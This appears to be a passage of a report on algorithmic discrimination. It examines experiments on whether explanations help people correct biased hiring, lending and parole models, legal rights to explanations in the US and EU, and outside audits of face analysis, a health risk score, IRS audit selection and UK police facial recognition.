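Influence measures how far a bid moves from the average bid made without a model (0) to the model's prediction (1). If that average is $150 and the model predicts $110, a bid of $130 means an influence of 0.5. When the more biased model predicted a price below what people would otherwise have bid, its influence was greater for Black hosts than for white hosts, by a median of 0.09. For the less biased model, the difference was about zero. So besides following unequal predictions, users were more willing to accept a low prediction when the host was Black. Explanations may have strengthened this tendency, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.061).

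Even so, the participants' bids were less unequal than the model's predictions, so they corrected part of its bias. When they bid on ten more listings without the model, their bids no longer differed significantly by race, whichever model they had used. Kuhl and Bush, by contrast, reported a lasting shift. Wang and colleagues note that their participants had used the model for only ten bids and had no feedback on whether its advice was good.

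The payment scheme may explain part of the result. An explanation showing that a Black host lowers the expected price reveals a bias, but it also helps someone who earns money by guessing that price accurately. Payment cannot be the only reason, though, because Goyal and colleagues paid participants a rate that did not depend on their answers.

### Telling users how biased the system is

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men, and that decision-makers should keep this ratio above 80%. Some participants who saw applicants' colleges also got a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows how participants' impact ratios changed. Only changes of 0.10 or more were statistically significant.

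| Comparison | Sex was an input | College was an input |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Users without explanations, after learning of the bias | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| The same, with the chart of colleges | – | +0.06 |
| Users with explanations, after learning of the bias | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| The same, with the chart of colleges | – | +0.16 |
| Explanations and news of the bias, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
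| The same, with the chart of colleges | – | +0.03 |

Statistics about the bias helped most when people also had explanations and knew which colleges were women's colleges. This makes sense because a user who knows only that the model is unfair to women cannot tell which rejections to reverse. But the improvement mostly made up for the harm the explanations had done. People who had all three made decisions no fairer, on average, than people who had neither explanations nor information about the bias.

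Some of the improvement could have come from practice or growing familiarity with the model. Every group received the information between the first and second sets of applicants, so there was no comparison group that judged the second set without it.

Participants' comments show how hard it was to correct for the bias. One person thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but was unsure how to recognise a discriminatory prediction from the charts. Others had seen the chart of colleges but could not remember which were which. Some noticed the unfair deduction for a women's college and still agreed with the rejection or gave a neutral answer. A lender could make the task easier by marking the proxy on every explanation, but if it knows which input is the proxy, it may be able to correct the model instead. Goyal and colleagues suggest that informing users is most useful when an organisation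 cannot change the model, for instance because it only has access to a vendor's service.

### Overruling the wrong recommendations

In one experiment, explanations that exposed the bias led to more equal results. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters face a similar task when they search the web for candidates, and a woman whom software mistakes for a teacher may never hear about a professorship. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies and recommendations. One group saw no explanations, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlighted words associated with men or women, such as pronouns and "husband". The researchers had trained a separate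 model on each type of word and chosen biographies on which the two models agreed.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. A review by Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments.

The distribution of errors between women and men did change. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male professors as teachers, a gap of about 19 percentage points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap narrowed to 9.7 points because participants mislabelled fewer women and more men. The rates of the opposite error, labelling a teacher as a professor, also became more equal. With job-related words highlighted, both gaps were wider than without explanations.

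The gap in error rates between two groups can shrink without better judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose people mislabel 40 of 100 female professors and 20 of 100 male professors as teachers. If they later mislabel 35 women and 25 men, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, but the total number of errors stays at 60. Five women are better off and five men are worse off. This is an improvement by the standard of equal error rates, but not what people usually hope for from a reviewer who understands the system.

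Participants who saw gendered words became more suspicious of the model in general. They rated its fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. Participants who rated its fairness lowest overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it highest overruled 31%. But the suspicious participants were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. The number of correct recommendations they rejected rose about as fast as the number of errors they fixed.

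The choice of biographies made such indiscriminate overruling look less harmful than it might be in practice. Of the 14 recommendations, 12 matched the stereotype that women are teachers and men are professors, and the researchers had made exactly half of those 12 wrong. Someone who overruled them at random would fix as many errors as they introduced. If 80% of a model's stereotypical recommendations were right, random overruling would spoil four correct recommendations for every error it fixed.

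Explanations that look respectable can make people's decisions less fair. The group shown job-related words considered the model fairer and passed on more of its bias, even though its recommendations and errors were the same for every group. A vendor could therefore make its customers' decisions less fair without changing any recommendations, by removing words like "she" and "husband" from the model's vocabulary and leaving it to rely on words associated with them.

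### A bias display beside every recommendation

The most favourable result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that put statistics about bias next to each recommendation. 48 American lay people, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, decided whether to grant parole. They saw each prisoner's photograph, age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record. The records came from the Florida data on COMPAS, and the researchers used each one for Black and white, male and female prisoners, so that no group had a worse history or a higher rate of reoffending.

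Every participant made decisions without software, with a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart, in varying order. The chart showed the size and direction of the system's bias between ethnic groups, and how much each input contributed to it. Participants could point at an input to see what its bias meant for each group.

Participants treated Black and white prisoners more equally when they had the software's recommendations, and more equally still when they also had the chart. The average gap in accuracy between the two groups was 26.6 points without software, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and the chart. The gap in how often participants denied parole fell from 27.1 to 18.8 to 14.4 points. After correction for the number of tests, seven of the ten measures of unequal treatment differed significantly across the three conditions. Overall accuracy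 stayed at about 60%, but the share of denials that were correct, meaning the prisoner did reoffend, rose from 45% to 53% to 63%. Daish and colleagues conclude that such charts can make decisions fairer, though they describe the improvement over recommendations alone as marginal.

The recommendations and charts were simulated. The recommendations were right half of the time for every group, and a random number generator supplied the bias in the charts. This gave the researchers control, but it also meant that the charts contained no information that could help anyone identify an unfair recommendation. If the charts had an effect, they probably made people more careful about race. Daish and colleagues argue instead that participants deliberately countered the bias they saw in the system. Distinguishing these explanations would require another condition in which people see a simple reminder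 to treat everyone equally.

A more serious problem is that participants made only 8 decisions without software, but 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap so that one person's bias against one group could not cancel out another person's bias against the other. With this measure, chance errors increase the average gap, especially when there are few decisions. With four prisoners from each group, a single extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points. The last column of the table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time for both groups.

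| Condition | Prisoners per group | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 4 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 26.7 |
| Recommendation | 8 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Recommendation and chart | 16 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

The measured gaps fall about as much as they would by chance alone, and none is clearly larger than the gap an unbiased person would produce. Chance would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank even though the charts dealt only with ethnicity. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers before the study and found it non-significant, but this is hard to accept given how large the gaps from chance are.

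The improvement in denials may have a similar cause. Half of the prisoners had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct, even without software. The average could be 45% only because the researchers averaged each person's own percentage, and someone who denies parole to only one or two people can easily get 0%. This happens more often in 8 decisions than in 32. A new analysis of only the first eight decisions in each condition could largely settle whether the number of decisions explains the improvement.

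Participants found the system less usable with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for recommendations alone. They correctly identified how biased the system was 65% of the time and whom it was biased against 60% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Experiments that showed lay people the bias had conflicting results. Highlighting gendered words made results more equal in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, but showing sex or race as an input made them less equal in Goyal's and Wang's. One likely reason is that the trait seemed more like evidence in the latter two. The word "she" is a poor reason to infer that someone is a teacher, and participants saw few better reasons among the highlighted words. In the loan and rental data, sex and race did predict the outcome, and they appeared next to other inputs such as occupation or the number of beds. A user who disliked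 that the model counted being a woman against an applicant could still agree with the rejection because of the other inputs. One of Goyal's participants did this, writing that the factors other than gender still pointed to late payment.

The experiments also measured fairness differently. Goyal and colleagues compared approval rates, while Schoeffer and colleagues compared errors, so the same behaviour could look fairer in one study than in the other.

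Results were more consistent when explanations hid the bias. Participants rarely recognised it, whether it worked through a college, job-related words or an invented shortfall in education. In all three experiments, these explanations did not make decisions fairer while people were using the system. Most real systems resemble these cases, since few employers or lenders would buy software that openly lists sex or race among its reasons.

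It remains uncertain whether professionals would do better with explanations. They know more about the work and may have to answer for their decisions, but they also have targets to meet and an employer's interests to consider. The Commission's experiment was the only one of the six to recruit professionals, and it had no group that received recommendations without reasons. Explanations can reduce over-reliance in skilled work. Kuhl and Bush cite a study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced it by 21% in a clinical task, compared with scores for the importance of each input. But that result concerns mistaken advice in general. A clinician may be able to check a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, but a recruiter can't check for a difference between groups by looking at one CV.

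An employer that stores each software recommendation along with the final decision can calculate impact ratios before and after human review, and check whether reviewers overrule the software more often for one group than for another. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring because the professionals in their experiment overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences about whom to hire.

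## Do explanations help the people who were refused?

A refused applicant has a stronger motive to question a decision than the recruiter or loan officer who made it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes three uses of an explanation: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change before applying again. American and European law give some refused people a right to reasons. But the reasons describe one person's case, and a discriminatory outcome is usually a difference between groups.

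### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant its specific main reasons or how to request them. The regulation includes a sample form on which the lender can tick reasons such as "length of employment".

A model with hundreds of inputs may refuse someone for a reason that is not on the checklist. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist unless it accurately reflects their reasons (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03*, 2024). An earlier circular, summarised in Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, covered lenders' duty to explain decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, as shown on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page for the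 earlier circular and in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) for the later one. Lenders must still give reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it.

The regulator has since weakened the protection against unequal outcomes. In April 2026 it published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the regulator's interpretation. None of the three main changes it lists concerns the duty to give reasons. A borrower can therefore still find out why a lender refused her, but the regulation no longer supports the argument that the reason unjustifiably excludes more people from her group than from others.

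Job applicants have no general federal right to reasons, though New York City makes employers tell them in advance that software will assess them.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and lets them contest those decisions. It mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, which is part of the law's preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that scholars argued for years over whether the law therefore gave people a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman said it did, while Wachter and colleagues disagreed because recitals are not binding. Selbst and Powles thought the question was badly framed, because the law's various rights together required explanations in practice.

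A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. Her appeal led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which settled what explanation the law requires.

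The Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency used a different profile from the one it showed her, it must explain the discrepancy.

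CK also needed a way to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), and the value it gave to each factor. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not grant her the list. It held that when a company objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a general rule denying access to information that would reveal trade secrets.

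The GDPR's right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether the right covers a job applicant whose recruiter considers a score along with other evidence.

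Article 86 of the EU AI Act is also meant for decisions of this kind. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes hiring software. A person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

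It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The amendments that the European Union adopted in July postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for systems in Annex III. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists hiring software and that lawmakers chose not to delay Article 86.

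For credit scoring, Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over Article 86 of the AI Act, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. The directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of how the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of any automated processing. Górski wants courts to read "explanation" broadly enough to include a legal justification. A lender that says an applicant's age counted for 40% of the refusal would then also have to say why the law allows it to use age. This would bring the explanation closer to the justification that discrimination law requires, but the applicant would still need to know that outcomes differed between groups.

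### Two true reasons and one pattern

Suppose a lender approves people who have been in their job for at least two years and whose debts are below 40% of their income. It refuses Lena, from group B, because she has been in her job for one year. It refuses Mark, from group A, because his debts are 45% of his income. Both reasons are true, and both applicants would have got the loan if that one fact had been different. Neither letter gives any hint of discrimination. These are the lender's decisions on all 400 applicants:

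| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Refused for time in job | 20 | 80 |
| Refused for debts | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 140 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 0.57 and z is 6.0, so this is adverse impact. The difference comes entirely from the rule about time in the job. Even if all 180 refused applicants compared letters, they could not establish adverse impact. They would find that 120 of them were from B and 60 from A, but the refusal rates would be equal if twice as many people had applied from B as from A.

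The same letters and table could also conceal a worse problem, that the lender applied its rule more leniently to group A. Perhaps only 20 applicants from group A had been in their jobs for less than two years, and the lender refused them all. Or perhaps 80 had, as in group B, and the lender waived the rule for 60 of them. The reason Lena was given would be true in both cases, but in the second she would probably have got the loan if she had belonged to group A.

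To tell these possibilities apart, Lena needs to see the decisions on applicants from A who had also been in their jobs for a short time. If the lender treated them as it treated her, she needs selection rates for both groups to show indirect discrimination, and then evidence on whether time in the job predicts repayment. The list of scores in CK's case would have been a start, but the expert wanted it to check CK's score. Such a list would also need to include each person's group to reveal a disparity.

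An individual explanation can reveal discrimination when the protected characteristic is itself an input. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh discuss a model that the Austrian employment service designed to predict whether jobseekers would find work. The model deducted points for being a woman, having care responsibilities or being a citizen of a non-EU country. People whose predicted chance of finding work was at least 66% or below 25% were to get no support. If a woman scored below 25%, an accurate breakdown of her score by input would show her that her sex had counted against her.

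Fahimi and colleagues consider such deductions a "societal bias" if they accurately reflect women's worse chances of finding work. They argue that this calls for political action, since correcting the software would not remove the inequality. They may be right about the cause, but an accurate prediction can still lead to an unlawful decision. The agency could have used the same prediction to give women more support.

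### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation can double as advice. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who would have received a loan by asking for $16,000 less. Researchers use the term recourse for a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing something within their power. To find the best advice, software solves a minimisation problem:

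minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ F(x)

Here x is the applicant's current data, x′ is the changed data, and c measures how hard it is to get from one to the other. The model's score f must reach the cut-off t. F(x) is the set of changes the applicant could actually make, which may include getting a raise but does not include getting younger.

Suppose a lender subtracts an applicant's debts from her annual income, both in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €16,000 scores 14, so she could qualify by earning €6,000 more or owing €6,000 less. If c measures the change in euros, it is the same for both options. If c measures the time needed in months, and she can repay €500 a month but would need three years to get the raise, c is lowest if she repays debt for 12 months.

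Another applicant with the same income and debts would get the same advice, and it would be just as accurate. But if rent and childcare leave her only €200 a month, she would need 30 months. If such expenses are more common in one group, equally good explanations are worth less to its members. Refused applicants from that group may also be further from the cut-off, as in this example:

| Typical refused applicant | Group A | Group B |
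|---|---|---|
| Debt to repay before approval | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Available for repayment each month | €400 | €300 |
| Time needed | 10 months | 20 months |

The lender might approve 60% of both groups, and an audit of selection rates would then find nothing wrong. An auditor would have to calculate recourse for all the refused applicants, using realistic estimates of the effort required, and compare the groups to detect the difference. A lender that did this could look for a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap. It would also have to keep its standards stable, since an applicant who follows the advice for 20 months gains little if a new model then refuses her.

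Useful advice can also hide discrimination. In one of Górski's examples, a lender would have approved the applicant if they had been 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but they can use this explanation as evidence in an age discrimination complaint. Recourse software that considers only feasible changes would leave age out and might tell the applicant to cancel a credit card instead. So a person who wants to contest a refusal needs to see the changes that such software excludes.

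### Explanations and successful challenges

No study appears to have measured whether giving reasons to refused people reduces discrimination. The legal cases show that people can win a right to information, which is different from winning a better decision. The Court of Justice ruled on CK's case more than five years after she won in the Austrian court, and the case concerned what the agency had to tell her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the Court does not decide the underlying dispute, which went back to Vienna.

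Fahimi and colleagues argue that how useful explanations are for exposing bias depends partly on whether people receive them and have the resources to act on them. If applicants with more money or education contest refusals more often, a right to explanations could help them most and widen the gap between groups. A lender could test this by randomly giving some refused applicants detailed reasons and others the standard notice, then comparing how many from each group contest the decision or later get a loan.

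### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, discrimination came to light even though the affected families had received no proper explanation. Over more than a decade, the tax office, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature, and left many families deep in debt.

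Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model that the Dutch tax office used to select applications for checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but the system gave no reasons for the scores, so parents could not get a useful answer from the person handling their case. Some parents later obtained their files, but officials had blacked out much of the text.

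The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many of the parents, so she could see a pattern across their cases. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's harsh treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had the power to demand internal records, concluded that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, and the government resigned a month later.

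Nationality was an input, so an honest explanation of a single risk score could have exposed its use much earlier. Parents would still have needed figures for all applicants to show how much more often the model selected people without Dutch nationality. An explanation of the selection also would not have changed the policy of reclaiming the whole benefit over a small mistake, which caused much of the harm. The government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, and the Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

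## Did outside audits lead companies and agencies to reduce bias?

In the Netherlands, a lawyer, journalists and a regulator looked at many families' cases together and exposed discrimination. Researchers have also measured bias in face analysis software, in a hospital's risk score, in the selection of American tax returns and in British police searches. The company or agency in charge responded all four times. But the face analysis software is the only one of the four for which independent researchers have published a second test of the corrected products that customers were using.

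### Face analysis software

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified almost no lighter-skinned men but up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

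The audit named the companies, and all three released new versions. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that it had changed its training data and testing. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
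|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The improvement is too large to be due to chance. Even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 errors on 271 darker-skinned women to 46, or 17%. IBM's own test had found an error rate of 3.5%, but it counted only answers for which the program's confidence score was at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, so their repeat audit also checked IBM's account of its correction.

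The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. A difference-in-differences estimate of the audit's effect requires their 2017 error rates, which nobody measured on these portraits. If Amazon's rate was 50% in 2017, it fell by 19 points without an audit, about as much as Microsoft's and IBM's did with one. If it was 32%, it fell by only 1 point, which would suggest that almost none of the improvement at the audited companies was a general trend. The results fit both possibilities, but they do prove that much lower error rates were achievable at the time, which made it harder for Amazon and Kairos to blame the technology.

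Microsoft's blog post and the timing make it likely that the audit had some influence, although the companies may already have been working on new versions. The companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, and a program can improve on official portraits while still doing badly on dim or blurred pictures. Neither study measured a change in how organisations treated people, because guessing someone's sex is not in itself a decision to hire or arrest them. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature.

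### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers use a risk score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as more time with nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

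The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per patient each year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A low predicted cost could therefore reflect either good health or poor access. A feature attribution would have explained the predicted cost without revealing that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers calculated that if the programme had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically considered for it, up from 17.7%.

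The researchers took the finding to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version of the algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The researchers got that figure by recalculating scores on stored records. Both versions scored the same patients, so changes in the patients or their doctors cannot explain the reduction. But the new version was trained partly to predict chronic conditions, which the researchers also used to measure its bias, so some improvement was expected. A more demanding test would use an outcome the new version was not trained to predict, such as later emergency admissions.

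The paper presented the new version as a step towards a future product. In October 2019, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, and told it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software was free of racial bias. No published study appears to have compared which patients got extra help before and after a correction.

Such a study would matter because doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, so they might have passed on only part of the benefit of a better score. The hospital's records show that about 19% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given about 18%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions about 27%. The doctors therefore corrected only a little of the score's bias.

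### Which taxpayers the IRS checks

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to check. It does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues inferred race from names and neighbourhoods in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). They estimated that the IRS checked Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a wide range because the inference is uncertain. The team included Treasury economists and worked with the government's own data, so this was less of an outside audit than *Gender Shades*.

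Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, so poverty alone does not explain the difference. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing returns and found that looking for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Those rates tended to rise when the aim was to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, to avoid audits that find nothing, or to limit the number of complicated returns audited.

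Suppose one claimant has a 90% chance of having overclaimed $2,000 for a child, and another, who runs a small business, has a 60% chance of owing an extra $5,000. Checking the first should recover $1,800 on average, and checking the second $3,000. An agency that wants to recover the most money will check the business owner, while one that wants few fruitless checks will check the parent. Business owners' returns also take more work to check, and Black claimants are less likely to have business income. As with the health score, the choice of goal for the software produced a racial difference even though nobody used race.

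The IRS accepted the main finding. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported it. In September he announced that the agency would change how it selected EITC returns for audit and substantially reduce audits by mail of people claiming the EITC and some other credits.

No published study appears to have repeated the racial comparison for returns selected after these changes. A fall in the number of EITC checks would not show that the disparity had narrowed. If the IRS checks 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, halving all checks leaves rates of 1.5% and 0.5%, so Black claimants are still three times as likely to be checked. Later figures would also reflect the loss of about a quarter of the agency's staff in 2025. To isolate the effect of the new selection rules, the IRS could run the old and new software on the same year's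 returns and compare which taxpayers each one selects.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

British police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained user and an investigating officer are then supposed to check the matches.

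The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in a test database of about 180,000, and 3,914 searches for volunteers who did not. Any match in the second set was false.

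| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, all groups | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

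At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about 100 times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise because there were hardly any false matches for white women, but the difference between white people (0.04%) and Asian and Black people (4.0% and 5.5%) was far too large to be due to chance. A false match may make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database, usually someone from the same group as the person the police are looking for.

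Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches, but the software then found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the white ones and 98% of the Asian ones. Police would miss a larger share of Black suspects, which is a different harm from suspecting innocent people.

The police briefly raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the test results in September 2024, and the council ordered a threshold at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month,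 that would cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500.

These figures include both correct and false leads. In the laboratory, searches with a threshold of 0.85 still found 97% of the people who were in the database, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But most of the laboratory's pictures were clear, and a blurred still from a street camera may get a low score even when the match is correct. To weigh the lost leads against the reduction in bias, the police would need to know how many matches at each threshold led to the right person.

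For more than a year, few people outside government and the police could question the decision. The policing minister, Jones (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Police* that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the problem only the week before and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

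When the Home Office published the report, it said it had acted on the findings. It had bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and the laboratory found that this algorithm could be used at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police had reissued their guidance to users, and the government had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The old software stayed in use in the meantime.

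The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in force. According to the Home Office's summary, the chance of finding the right person at the police's setting is over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of the laboratory's searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. The real rate could be higher, because the police search about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory did.

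Little had changed by the spring of 2026. In March, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) asked whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether they would have to use the new one only at its unbiased settings. Six days later, Jones told Parliament that the police would test the new system "in the coming months". She said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and that a chief constable sets one for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council. The council, which withdrew the higher threshold in 2024, could therefore choose a biased setting for the new software too.

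In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to produce false matches for people from ethnic minorities, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Inspectors also found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces did not always record their searches. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That total may include searches of other databases, but 74% is so far above 14% that the police are unlikely to have returned to the stricter threshold.

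That month, the Home Office announced in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the government intends to create an independent body with the power to enforce standards. This body could require the police to use an unbiased setting, which neither the laboratory nor the data regulator made them do.

If the new algorithm does reduce false matches, the laboratory's test may be only partly responsible. The Home Office had commissioned the test partly to guide its investment decisions, so it may already have been planning a replacement. An ordinary software upgrade might also have achieved some of the improvement. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the police database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and quoted the vendor's claim that later versions were much less biased.

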